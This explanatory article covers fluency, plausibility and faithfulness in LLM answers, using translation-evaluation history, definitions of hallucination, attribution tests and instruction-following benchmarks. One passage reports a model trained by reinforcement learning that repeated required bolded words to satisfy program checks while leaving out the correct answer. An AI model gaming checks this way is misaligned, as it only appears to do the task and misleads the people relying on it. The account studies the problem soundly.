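# Faithfulness and Fluency in the Answers of Large Language Models

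## What are fluency, plausibility, truth and faithfulness?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these programs to answer questions, shorten documents, translate, and sort survey replies into categories. For most of these tasks, the user sets conditions, such as how long the answer should be or what it should leave out, and often supplies a document from which the answer must come. The task specification is everything that determines what counts as a proper answer, including these conditions and any supplied material. A constraint is a single requirement that an answer either meets or fails. The source is the supplied text.

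An answer is faithful when it agrees with its task specification, which includes both the request and the source. An answer can easily be faithful to one but not the other. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with fluency, plausibility and factuality. Fluency is how well a text reads as language, regardless of its content. Plausibility is how likely an answer seems to a reader who has not checked it. Factuality, or truth, is agreement with the facts. Researchers often call unsupported content "hallucination", but they differ over whether this means unsupported by the facts, the source or the request.

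### A leaflet and five answers

Suppose a museum leaflet reads, in full:

> The lighthouse at Carrow Point began operating in 1874. Ann Doyle kept it for its first nineteen years. In that time the lamp went dark only once, in 1891, when geese flew into the lantern and broke the glass.

A visitor gives the leaflet to a language model and asks, "According to this leaflet, why did the lamp go dark, and in what year? Answer in one sentence, and leave out the keeper's name." Suppose that the leaflet is accurate, and that Doyle's logbook, which the visitor did not give the model, records that the lamp was burning again by midnight. Here are five possible answers.

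| Answer | Fluent | Plausible | True | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geese flew into the lantern in 1891 and broke the glass. | yes | doubtful | yes | yes |
| A winter gale broke the lantern glass in 1891. | yes | yes | no | no: the source has geese |
| Geese broke the lantern glass in 1891, and the lamp was burning again by midnight. | yes | doubtful | yes | no: midnight is not in the source |
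| Ann Doyle's lamp went dark in 1891 because geese broke the lantern glass. | yes | doubtful | yes | no: it names the keeper |
| In 1891 geese was fly in lantern and the glass of it did broke. | no | doubtful | yes | yes |

The answer about the gale is the more worrying one because it reads well, storms do wreck lighthouses, and it meets both of the visitor's conditions by being one sentence long and leaving out the keeper's name. The visitor could detect the error only by comparing the answer with the leaflet. Plausibility always depends on the reader. The answer about the geese sounds a little odd to the visitor, but a lighthouse keeper used to birds striking the glass might find it more likely than the one about the gale.

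The answer about midnight is true, and some people would call it helpful, but the visitor asked for the leaflet's account, and nobody could tell from the leaflet alone when the lamp came back on. Every claim in the answer that names Ann Doyle is grounded, meaning that the source supports it, but the answer still fails because it breaks a constraint.

If the leaflet had a misprint and the geese really came in 1892, the first answer in the table would still be faithful to the leaflet, but it would be false. An answer that gave the year as 1892 would be true but unfaithful.

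Researchers usually define a source's support for a claim using entailment, a notion borrowed from logic and linguistics. One text entails another when a reader who accepts the first must accept the second. The leaflet entails "Birds damaged the lantern". It also entails "The lamp did not go dark in 1880", although it never mentions that year, because Doyle's nineteen years ran from 1874 to 1893 and the lamp failed only once in that time, in 1891. It does not entail "The geese died", however likely that is. Entailment runs one way, since a reader who accepts that birds damaged the lantern need not accept that they were geese. A text can also entail something false, as the leaflet would if it contained a misprinted date.

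Entailment covers only the part of faithfulness that concerns the source. The answer that names Ann Doyle follows completely from the leaflet, so it would pass an entailment test.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one of them, the program adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. If *c* stands for the leaflet and the request, the probability of a whole answer made of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is the product of the steps:

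$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = p(x_1 \mid c)\; p(x_2 \mid c, x_1)\cdots p(x_n \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Training sets these probabilities. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Grammar and idiom affect nearly every token, so errors in them raise the penalty throughout the text, and training removes them. The facts, a leaflet or a visitor's conditions affect the penalty only so far as they help to predict the next token, because the penalty does not compare an answer with any of them.

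Faithfulness to a document often helps a model predict the text that follows, because that text tends to agree with the document. A model with the leaflet in its input will therefore probably write "geese". But writing about lighthouses often mentions gales, so the model may still write "gales" despite the leaflet. Plausibility comes closest to being a by-product of this training, since wording that is common in text tends to seem likely to readers, though a model that picks words at random from the likely ones can still produce something strange. Developers then train the model further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions and keeps to its sources. This makes a faithful answer more likely but does not guarantee one.

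### Two ratings for one translation

The practice of scoring how a text reads separately from what it conveys comes from machine translation and is older than large language models. In the 1960s the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a body of the US National Academy of Sciences, paid the Harvard psychologist John B. Carroll to work out how to measure the quality of a translation. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), the short account in ALPAC's report, names intelligibility and fidelity to the sense of the original as two major characteristics of a translation. They are conceptually independent, because a translation could be highly intelligible and still get the original wrong.

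In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) had raters score translated sentences for intelligibility and fidelity. A rater first read a translated sentence alone and scored its intelligibility from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. The rater took whatever meaning the translation offered, then read the original and scored how much it added to or corrected that meaning. A 9 meant that the original completely changed or reversed the meaning, so a high score indicated low fidelity.

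Carroll used six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by human translators and three by machines. He drew 144 sentences at random from four passages, shuffled them so that raters could not rely on context, and arranged the sets so that no rater saw the same sentence in two versions. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian compared the translations with a carefully prepared English version, and eighteen readers of Russian compared them with the original.

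When averaged over raters, sentences and passages, the two ratings had an almost perfect inverse relation. The more readable a translation was, the less information the original added. The undergraduates gave the human versions mean intelligibility ratings of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine versions 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The informativeness ratings separated the six versions in the same way.

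That correlation is weaker evidence than it first seems. It rests on six averages, three from competent translators and three from crude programs, and almost any two sensible measures of quality would have correlated across them. The ratings agreed less closely for individual sentences, though the two write-ups differ on how much less. ALPAC says the ratings conveyed different information only for "a few particular sentences", while Carroll found "numerous" sentences well off the line.

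One of them shows the problem. The Russian means "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." The careful, published human translation has "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton." The undergraduates gave this translation 8.33 for intelligibility, then saw the correct version and rated it 5.67 for informativeness. One of the machine translations, "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", scored 7.00 and 2.00, so it was less intelligible but closer to the meaning of the Russian.

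Carroll nonetheless concluded from the averages that, for scientific translation, it would be "entirely adequate" to have intelligent readers rate only intelligibility, not fidelity. This was cheaper, and raters agreed more closely on intelligibility. Among the undergraduates, the estimated error variance was 1.41 for intelligibility and 3.08 for informativeness. Since the two ratings of a sentence normally summed to about 10, Carroll added that an evaluator who suspected a translator of being prone to infidelity could collect both and look for totals that strayed from 10. The published translator's sentence about automata, for example, has a total of 14.

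In the 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA (called ARPA for part of the decade) revived the separation, calling the two properties adequacy and fluency. Its first evaluation, in 1992, used panels of professional translators. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that the panels were hard to recruit and slow to reach consensus, so the organisers turned to people who knew only English. For adequacy, these evaluators received an expert translation cut into fragments, most shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of the information in each fragment appeared in the machine's version. For fluency, they judged each sentence of the machine's version as English, without a reference text. The organisers settled on a scale of 1 to 5 for both and converted the averages to a score between 0 and 1.

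The early results looked much like Carroll's. *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by White, O'Connell and Carlson, reports a trial with nine evaluators in which the same entry scored highest on both adequacy (0.86) and fluency (0.85), and another scored lowest on both (0.25 and 0.21). However, the evaluators had rated the same passages on both scales, so an impression formed on one could influence the rating on the other. The organisers recognised this "halo" effect, and in the August 1994 round they gave each evaluator different texts for each measure.

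That round provides the best of these data. It covered 100 newspaper articles in each of three languages (French, Spanish and Japanese), and several systems translated each set into English. The scores still rose and fell together enough for White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, to infer a "common kernel" of quality behind them, though the paper gives no coefficients. In *Predicting Intelligibility from Fidelity in MT Evaluation*, White later plotted the two scores for about 1,800 translations. Fluency and adequacy rose together, but "with wild variation along the way". Translations with high fluency also had high adequacy, but some translations conveyed the content in poor English.

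In *Automatically predicting MT systems rankings compatible with Fluency, Adequacy or Informativeness scores*, Rajman and Hartley (2001) took six sets of translations from the same data, one of them human, and checked whether the articles that scored better for fluency within each set also scored better for adequacy. The relation was positive in every set, but across all six it held only at a confidence level of 60 per cent, where the usual standard is 95. So fluency separated good systems from bad ones fairly well, but it was much less useful for telling which of a single system's translations were good, which is the kind of judgement a person reading a single answer has to make.

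Of the entrants, IBM's Candide was the most like a present-day language model, because it used a statistical model of language, trained on Canadian parliamentary proceedings in French and English. In the January 1994 round, Candide came close to the best French system for fluency (0.524 against 0.554) but fell well behind it for adequacy (0.638 against 0.786). On the August articles, Rajman and Hartley ranked it third of six for fluency and fifth for adequacy. Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, later noticed something similar in automatic scoring. BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one, often overestimated the adequacy of statistical systems. One system in two rounds is thin evidence, but the gap is consistent with training on likely wording, which would help fluency more than adequacy.

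Both designs could also fail to penalize invented content. The DARPA evaluators checked whether the expert's content was present in the machine's version, so a translation that contained all of it plus an invented sentence would lose nothing for adequacy. Carroll meant unjustified additions to count against fidelity, but the informativeness scale describes an addition only at 0, the best possible mark, which Carroll intended for translators who had filled in a meaning from context. The lighthouse answer that adds the relighting at midnight would do very well on either scale. No one in these experiments had to score fidelity to the request, because every translator had the same one.

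Rating both properties nevertheless became standard. Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, describes separate five-point scales for fluency and adequacy as the traditional measure in the field's regular competitions.

### Why good prose used to be evidence

With the machine translation programs of the 1960s and 1990s, good English was some evidence of a good translation, because the same errors spoiled both. In *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, White and Taylor (1998) print a Japanese sentence about a class of some thirty students, 70 per cent of them Japanese. One program translated the last part as "the inside seven tenths was the Japanese person". It had chosen the wrong senses for the words and lost the relations between them, which damaged the English as plainly as the meaning. Such programs had little ability to write fluent sentences that meant something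 different from the original.

White imagined a program that printed President Bush's inauguration address whatever the input. It would score high for intelligibility and usually very low for fidelity. White was joking about a system nobody would build, but a language model can come close to it by producing polished prose on the right subject that departs from the source in a detail or two.

An invented example shows how fluency can become weaker evidence of faithfulness. Suppose that 50 of 100 translations are faithful, and that 45 of the faithful ones read well but only 5 of the unfaithful ones do. A reader who picks a well-written translation then has a 90 per cent chance (45 in 50) of getting a faithful one. Now suppose that only the systems' English improves, so that all 50 faithful translations read well and so do 48 of the unfaithful ones. The chance drops to 51 per cent (50 in 98),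 barely better than the 50 per cent chance from picking at random. The number of faithful translations hasn't changed. But the strength of fluency as evidence depends on how many times more often faithful translations read well than unfaithful ones, and that ratio has fallen from 9 to about 1.04.

Current models are faithful much more often than the programs that DARPA tested, so an answer today is more likely than not to be faithful, but good prose is only weak further evidence that it is. Nearly everything these models write in English would earn an 8 or a 9 on Carroll's scale of intelligibility, so the scale can't separate the faithful texts from the rest. In 1966 it was reasonable to save work by rating intelligibility alone. Rating the lighthouse answers that way now would reject the faithful one, because it is in broken English, and keep the one that mentions the gale.

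## What must an answer be faithful to?

If readers can no longer tell from the prose whether an answer is faithful, they have to compare it with something else, and researchers disagree about what. Some compare it only with the source. Others also compare it with the user's instructions, and some check whether the answer contradicts itself. The same answer about the lighthouse can therefore count as an error in one study but not in another.

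### Fidelity to a source

The older definition comes from tasks such as summarisation, where the source changes but the instruction hardly does. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it.

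One example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen to run for mayor of London, probably against Labour's Sadiq Khan. One program's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". That error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it shows that Khan had held the office. Another program gave Goldsmith the first name "Nigel", which is an extrinsic error because that name appears nowhere in the article.

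Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, kept both terms, citing the earlier paper, but defined them differently. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a claim that the source neither supports nor refutes. If a source dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If a source mentions that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, but not where, a summary that adds that China has begun them contains an extrinsic one.

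These two tests can give opposite results. The answer that a gale broke the lantern is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, because the leaflet does not mention a gale, but intrinsic for Ji and colleagues, because the leaflet says geese broke it. The classifications are reversed for the answer "In 1891 geese broke the lantern glass, which dated from 1874." Its error is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, because the glass and the year 1874 both come from the leaflet. However, 1874 is when the lighthouse began operating, and someone could have replaced the glass since then. The leaflet therefore does not contradict the answer, which makes the error extrinsic for Ji and colleagues. A reader who wants to compare the share of extrinsic errors in two studies first has to find out which test each study used.

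Later papers changed the definition of "extrinsic" again. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries that are hard to judge, reserves the term for unsupported content that is also not factual. By that definition, the relighting at midnight that the lighthouse answer adds is not extrinsic, because the logbook confirms it. In *FG-PRM* (2024), which concerns mathematical reasoning, extrinsic errors include mistakes in calculation.

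The meaning of "source" also varies. Ji and colleagues explain that the source is the input text in summarisation, the data table in table description, and the earlier conversation or a supplied passage in dialogue. Research on answering open questions often treats all world knowledge as the source, so faithfulness means the same as truth. Ji and colleagues prefer to distinguish faithfulness from factuality.

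### Fidelity to the request as well

A definition based only on the source doesn't rule out the answer that names Ann Doyle. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a wider definition in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, arguing that people now give these models instructions for all kinds of tasks. They classified conflicts with real-world facts as failures of factuality. They classified departures from the instruction or the supplied context, and contradictions within the answer, as failures of faithfulness.

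Their example of a departure from the instruction is a user who asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and receives "The capital of France is Paris." The reply is fluent and true, but it answers the question instead of translating it. They exclude departures that serve safety guidelines, so a model that refuses a malicious request is not hallucinating. Their example of a departure from context is a summary that places the source of the Nile in "mountain ranges" when the context places it in the Great Lakes region. Their example of self-contradiction is a solution of 2*x* + 3 = 11 that correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

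Self-contradiction fits awkwardly here. If a consistent source entails everything in an answer, the answer can't contradict itself, so checking the answer against such a source already catches the fault. A separate category for self-contradiction is useful mainly when there is no source, or when nobody knows the truth. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) cites a summary from research on medical notes that reports both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with colon cancer. A checker can see that at least one of these must be wrong without knowing which. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) puts contradiction in a separate class from both faithfulness and factuality, which seems the better arrangement.

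"Faithful" has another established sense when applied to a model's written reasoning: a faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should define and evaluate this kind of faithfulness separately from plausibility, and should treat it as a matter of degree. A model could answer "geese, in 1891", which is faithful to the leaflet, but give an unfaithful explanation by saying that it relied on the leaflet's last sentence when something else in the input had determined the answer. Comparing the explanation with the leaflet could not reveal this, and nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. Researchers therefore use indirect measures whose results vary with the task and the model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*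 (2026) still describes validating these measures as an open problem.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) refines the scheme of Huang and colleagues into eleven types of error, four factual and seven concerning faithfulness. Two of the seven are failures to follow instructions. A model may perform the wrong kind of task, such as answering the question about France instead of translating it, or it may perform the right task but miss a requirement such as length, format, subject or tone. The paper also lists contradiction, baseless information and omission as errors in using supplied context, and contradiction and "structural incoherence" (redundant, repetitive or disjointed statements) as errors within the answer itself.

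Most usefully, this taxonomy lets the task determine how closely an answer must follow its source. It counts baseless information as an error only when the task requires strict adherence to the context, and omission only when the task requires a complete account of it. Someone who asks for a story wants the model to invent things, while someone who asks for a paraphrase wants nothing added or dropped.

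Other parts are less convincing. Structural incoherence mostly concerns how a text reads, so it brings fluency back into a definition of faithfulness. The types are also hard to tell apart. Xu and colleagues had a language model insert errors of a named type into correct answers, and two annotators independently judged whether each error fitted its type. The annotators agreed on about 81 per cent of the errors, and only about 66 per cent passed without editing. The detector that Xu and colleagues trained often confused contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the answer, as one would expect if the two types overlap.

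Some authors don't count failures to follow instructions as failures of faithfulness. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) uses three classes: factual hallucination, faithfulness hallucination (which concerns only the supplied context) and instruction hallucination. The last covers wrong formats, ignored length limits, prohibited content and unanswered parts of a question. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead puts conflicts with the instruction and with the supplied material into one class, "input-conflicting". Its "context-conflicting" class covers conflicts with what the model has already written, not with what the user supplied.

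The museum visitor asked why the lamp went dark and in what year, according to the leaflet, and wanted an answer that left out the keeper's name. Five of these definitions apply to answers to this request as follows.

| Answer | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Cherif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames a gale | extrinsic | intrinsic | context | contradiction of input | faithfulness |
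| Dates the broken glass to 1874 | intrinsic | extrinsic | context | baseless information | faithfulness |
| Adds the relighting at midnight | extrinsic, but true | extrinsic | context | baseless information | faithfulness |
| Names Ann Doyle | no error | no error | instruction | missed requirement | instruction |
| Gives the geese but no year | no error | no error | instruction | missed requirement or omission | instruction |

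The answer without a year is the least settled case. Everything in it has support, so it counts as faithful under the source-only definitions. Zhang and colleagues treat incompleteness as a separate problem from hallucination. Their example is a reply that gives only two of the four promised steps for changing a tyre.

Instruction and source are worth scoring separately because they need different checks. But what counts as faithful to the source depends on the instruction. The midnight answer is wrong only because the visitor asked what was in the leaflet. If the visitor had supplied the leaflet as background and asked for everything known about that night, the same sentence would have been welcome. An evaluator therefore has to read the request before deciding what the source rules out, which favours the wider definition even if the evaluator reports two scores.

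### The "according to" test

These definitions all rely on a source supporting a claim, but most do not define support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact standard, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the passage that the system offers as its source, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

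Answers are often fragments, which must be expanded into full statements before the test can be applied. Suppose a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "25 years old". Nobody can check those three words alone. Rashkin and colleagues replace them with an explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning the words had in the conversation but can be understood outside it: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The passage gives Harrison's birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so a hearer can do the subtraction and agree. If the system had replied "the band was The Beatles", it would have been unclear which band was meant, so the reply would have no explicature and would fail before anyone consulted the source.

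Human raters follow the same order. They first see the answer and the conversation without the source, and judge whether they can understand the whole answer. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because raters who can see it tend to fill in what a vague answer leaves out. The raters then see the source and judge whether it fully supports the answer. One unsupported detail fails the whole answer, and so does misleading wording or missing context. Raters judge a summary as a whole, because two sentences that are each supported can convey something false in the wrong order.

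The rule about misleading wording covers errors that checking each fact separately would miss. Reiter quotes a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter thinks any statement that leads readers to believe something false should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

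The standard still depends on who the hearer is. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source with the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must already know that those three films make up the trilogy. In their trials, five trained raters judged each answer, and their agreement on attribution across four datasets ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The raters agreed less with two of the paper's authors, at 0.54 and 0.61 on the two datasets where the authors also rated answers. The authors were stricter. For example, when a question was about John Adams and the supporting sentence used only the name "adams", the raters accepted that this was the same man and the authors did not.

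Like an entailment test, AIS checks only whether an answer is faithful to its source, so the answer that names the keeper passes. It doesn't check whether the answer is relevant. It also doesn't check whether the source is correct, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to separate measures.

### Is a true addition an error?

The relighting at midnight fails the "according to" test although it happened. Researchers disagree about whether that makes it a fault.

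Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations that improve a summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge, though they admit that the field has no consensus on this. They argue that people draw on what they know when they summarise a text in their own words, and that a sports report is better when its writer has some understanding of the game. The article about Goldsmith doesn't give the year of the election, but the journalist who summarised it added "2016", and few readers would object.

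Results from Rashkin and colleagues support part of this case. They applied AIS to summaries that journalists had written for CNN and the Daily Mail, and only 54.1 per cent of the understandable ones were fully attributable to their articles. A program that copied sentences out of the articles scored 99.4 per cent. In a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics, the replies written by people scored 15.6 per cent, though a reply counted as attributable only if a single retrieved sentence supported it. These people weren't trying to keep strictly to one source, so the low scores don't mean they all wrote badly. AIS can't measure overall quality, because it rates copied sentences above journalists' own summaries.

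The case against additions is that the reader may be unable to check them. Ji and colleagues note that most researchers treat even helpful additions with caution because they cannot be verified from the source. The museum visitor, who has only the leaflet, cannot distinguish the true claim that the lamp was burning by midnight from a false claim that it stayed dark for a week. Maynez and colleagues' own experiment also weakens their position, since more than 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were erroneous. The programs they tested date from 2020 or earlier, and additions from current models are much more likely to be true, but the visitor still cannot tell which ones are false.

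Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination, mainly to have a clear rule. They concede that this covers some harmless content, such as an idea for a research paper, which nobody can verify but which may rest on widely accepted knowledge.

Bao and colleagues tried a compromise, labeling unsupported content by how objectionable it is. "Benign" content clearly lacks support in the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. Content is "questionable" if people might disagree about how to classify it. All other unsupported content is "unwanted". They applied these labels to summaries by ten models from 2024, on passages chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them.

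The ranking of the models changed with which labels were counted. When only unwanted content counted, 49 per cent of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, contained hallucinations, which put it fourth of ten. When questionable and benign content counted too, the figure was 84 per cent and the model tied for seventh. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both from OpenAI, swapped first and second place. These rates are high because the passages were hard. The reordering shows that which model hallucinates least can depend on whether true additions count as errors.

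The labels are hard to apply. Most annotators specialised in detecting hallucination, but before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. In the final labels, agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.58 when benign content counted as acceptable and questionable content formed a third class. Part of the difficulty is that "benign" depends on the reader's reaction. Bao and colleagues give the example of an answer that calls water odourless when the source passage claims it has a smell. The answer is true but contradicts its source. A chemist might welcome the correction, but someone checking what the passage claims would not.

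The line between an inference and an addition is also uncertain. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them, and a journalist summarizing it writes "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues count this as an intrinsic hallucination, although hardly anyone would notice it.

Reiter objects more generally to treating hallucination as yes-or-no, because some errors do much more harm than others. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, while wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. A system with more errors could be preferable if fewer of them were dangerous. This is a good reason to record how severe errors are, but severity doesn't determine whether something is an error.

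The request can usually settle that. A request for an answer "according to this leaflet" excludes the relighting, while a request for a lively introduction to the lighthouse allows it. When the request doesn't settle it, a model can mention the relighting and say that it comes from another source, so that the visitor knows which part the leaflet supports.

### Definitions in use

Evaluators often don't specify which of these positions they have taken. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucinations published between 2019 and 2024 at leading venues in language processing. In defining hallucination, evaluators differed in what they compared the output with, whether an error had to contradict that material or merely lack support in it, and how many kinds of error they distinguished.

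Most of the evaluations compared the output with the source. Seven compared it with external knowledge, and in eleven Schmidtová and colleagues could not tell what it was compared with. Five papers gave no definition of hallucination. Definitions were generally vague about whether an unsupported claim counted as an error or only a contradictory one did. Whether the midnight answer is an error depends on that distinction. The sample favoured papers that used the relevant terms most often, so it probably overrepresents authors who had thought about the subject.

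One evaluation defined hallucination as missing or incorrect information that could lead to errors in treatment after a patient leaves hospital. Unlike the source-only definitions, this one counts omissions and excludes harmless inventions. Raters in another evaluation were told to give a 0 for "no stuff that is not factual" and a 1 for anything incorrect, with the note that "gibberish also gets this". A false sentence in perfect English and a string of nonsense therefore receive the same score, so the results cannot show whether a system had a problem with truth or with fluency. They also don't measure faithfulness to a source.

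## How can one tell whether an answer meets every condition of a request?

The museum visitor asked for one sentence, based on the leaflet, saying why the lamp went dark and in what year, without naming the keeper. The obvious way to check an answer is to list these conditions and go through them one by one. A person can do that for a single answer, but comparing language models takes thousands of answers, so researchers have automated the checking in two main ways. Some write a small program for each condition. Others ask a judge model, a language model that scores other models' answers, a series of yes-or-no questions.

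### Checking by program

A program could check two of the visitor's conditions by counting sentences and searching for the word "Doyle". It would reject the answer that names the keeper and accept the other four, including the one that gives a gale as the cause. If it also searched for "geese" and "1891", it would reject the gale answer, but it would still accept "Geese had nothing to do with the failure of 1891."

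In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular benchmark of this kind (a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks). It has 541 requests and 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, a forbidden word, or no commas. To make the requests, they added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

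IFEval has two kinds of score: the share of all constraints that a model meets, and the share of requests in which it meets every constraint. The second is more useful to someone who needs every condition met. In November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 met 83.6 per cent of the constraints but fully satisfied only 76.9 per cent of the requests. For a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 55.8 and 43.1 per cent.

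Even constraints this simple have borderline cases. If a user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence about the cake in bold, a literal search fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compute a looser score. Their program checks eight versions of each answer, with and without its formatting marks, first line and last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. An answer that opens with "Sure, here it is:" can then pass, but so can one that is too long, if dropping a line brings it under the limit.

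Zhou and colleagues left out conditions such as "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what would satisfy them. Their programs also don't check whether an answer does the task. For example, one request was for the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, with the location and year, in less than 487 words. The model answered John Gamgee, London, 1876. The program checks only the length, so a short answer on an unrelated subject would also have passed.

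A model can learn to exploit this gap. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rewarding answers that programs found to meet the constraints. One request described a flower shop's sales and asked what price cut would bring the most profit. It also asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, and words including "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The model printed the required words in bold, over and over. The correct price cut is 19.6 yuan, but these checks do not penalize an answer for leaving it out.

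The same researchers built IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval that combines 58 new types of constraint with 300 requests from real conversations with a chatbot. One constraint requires an answer to contain two statements for every question. By mid-2025, models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring over 80 per cent on IFEval, but most leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored under 50 per cent on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its 25 types of constraint without learning to follow constraints in general.

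The gap between the two scores isn't good evidence of that by itself, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. A model trained on neither kind of constraint would probably still do worse on IFBench. One of their training experiments is more convincing because the test stayed the same. They trained some models on numbers outside the tested range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test had limits of 1 to 20. These models did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range.

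IFEval now does little to distinguish the best models. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had the highest score of the 64 models on LLM Stats' IFEval leaderboard, at 95 per cent. IFBench has partly replaced it. According to Ai2 (2026), which developed IFBench, the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis added it in 2025 to the index it uses to compare models' overall capability. Most program-checked benchmarks still focus on English, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes, and their rules don't always work in other languages. A ban on capital letters, for example, means nothing in Chinese.

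### Asking a judge model about each condition

A judge model can check conditions that a simple program cannot, such as whether a summary captures the overall sentiment of some reviews. Asking the judge for one overall mark is simplest, but even people disagree about what mark to give an answer that meets only some of the conditions. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits each request into yes-or-no questions.

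One of their requests is for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary must follow the reviews. They split this request into eight questions, one of which is whether every review is just one sentence long. If even one review has two sentences, the answer to that question is no.

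InFoBench contains 500 requests and 2,250 such questions. If request *i* has *m*ᵢ requirements, and *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 when the answer meets requirement *j* and 0 when it does not, a model's score is the share of all requirements that it meets:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

DRFR stands for Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. An answer to the hotel request in which one review is too long meets seven of the eight requirements, so it scores 87.5 per cent. Every question counts equally, so leaving out the customers' numbers lowers the score as much as making all ten reviews positive. *TOWER* (2024) tests ways of weighting InFoBench's questions, including one that arranges them in a tree.

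Experts agreed more when each request was split into yes-or-no questions. Qin and colleagues had three experts assess five models' answers to 50 requests, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. They measured how well the experts agreed on which of two models had answered better, using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.28 for the overall marks and 0.53 for the questions. The experts always gave the overall mark first, so they may have agreed more on the questions partly because they had already read the answers. When GPT-4 judged the answers, it matched the experts' majority verdict on 89 per cent of the questions and cost $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts.

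Qin and colleagues then had GPT-4 mark six models on the whole benchmark. The best, a later version of GPT-4, met 89.4 per cent of the requirements, and the worst met 78.4 per cent. All six did best on content and style and worst on numerical and linguistic constraints, so a program could have checked some of the conditions they missed most by counting.

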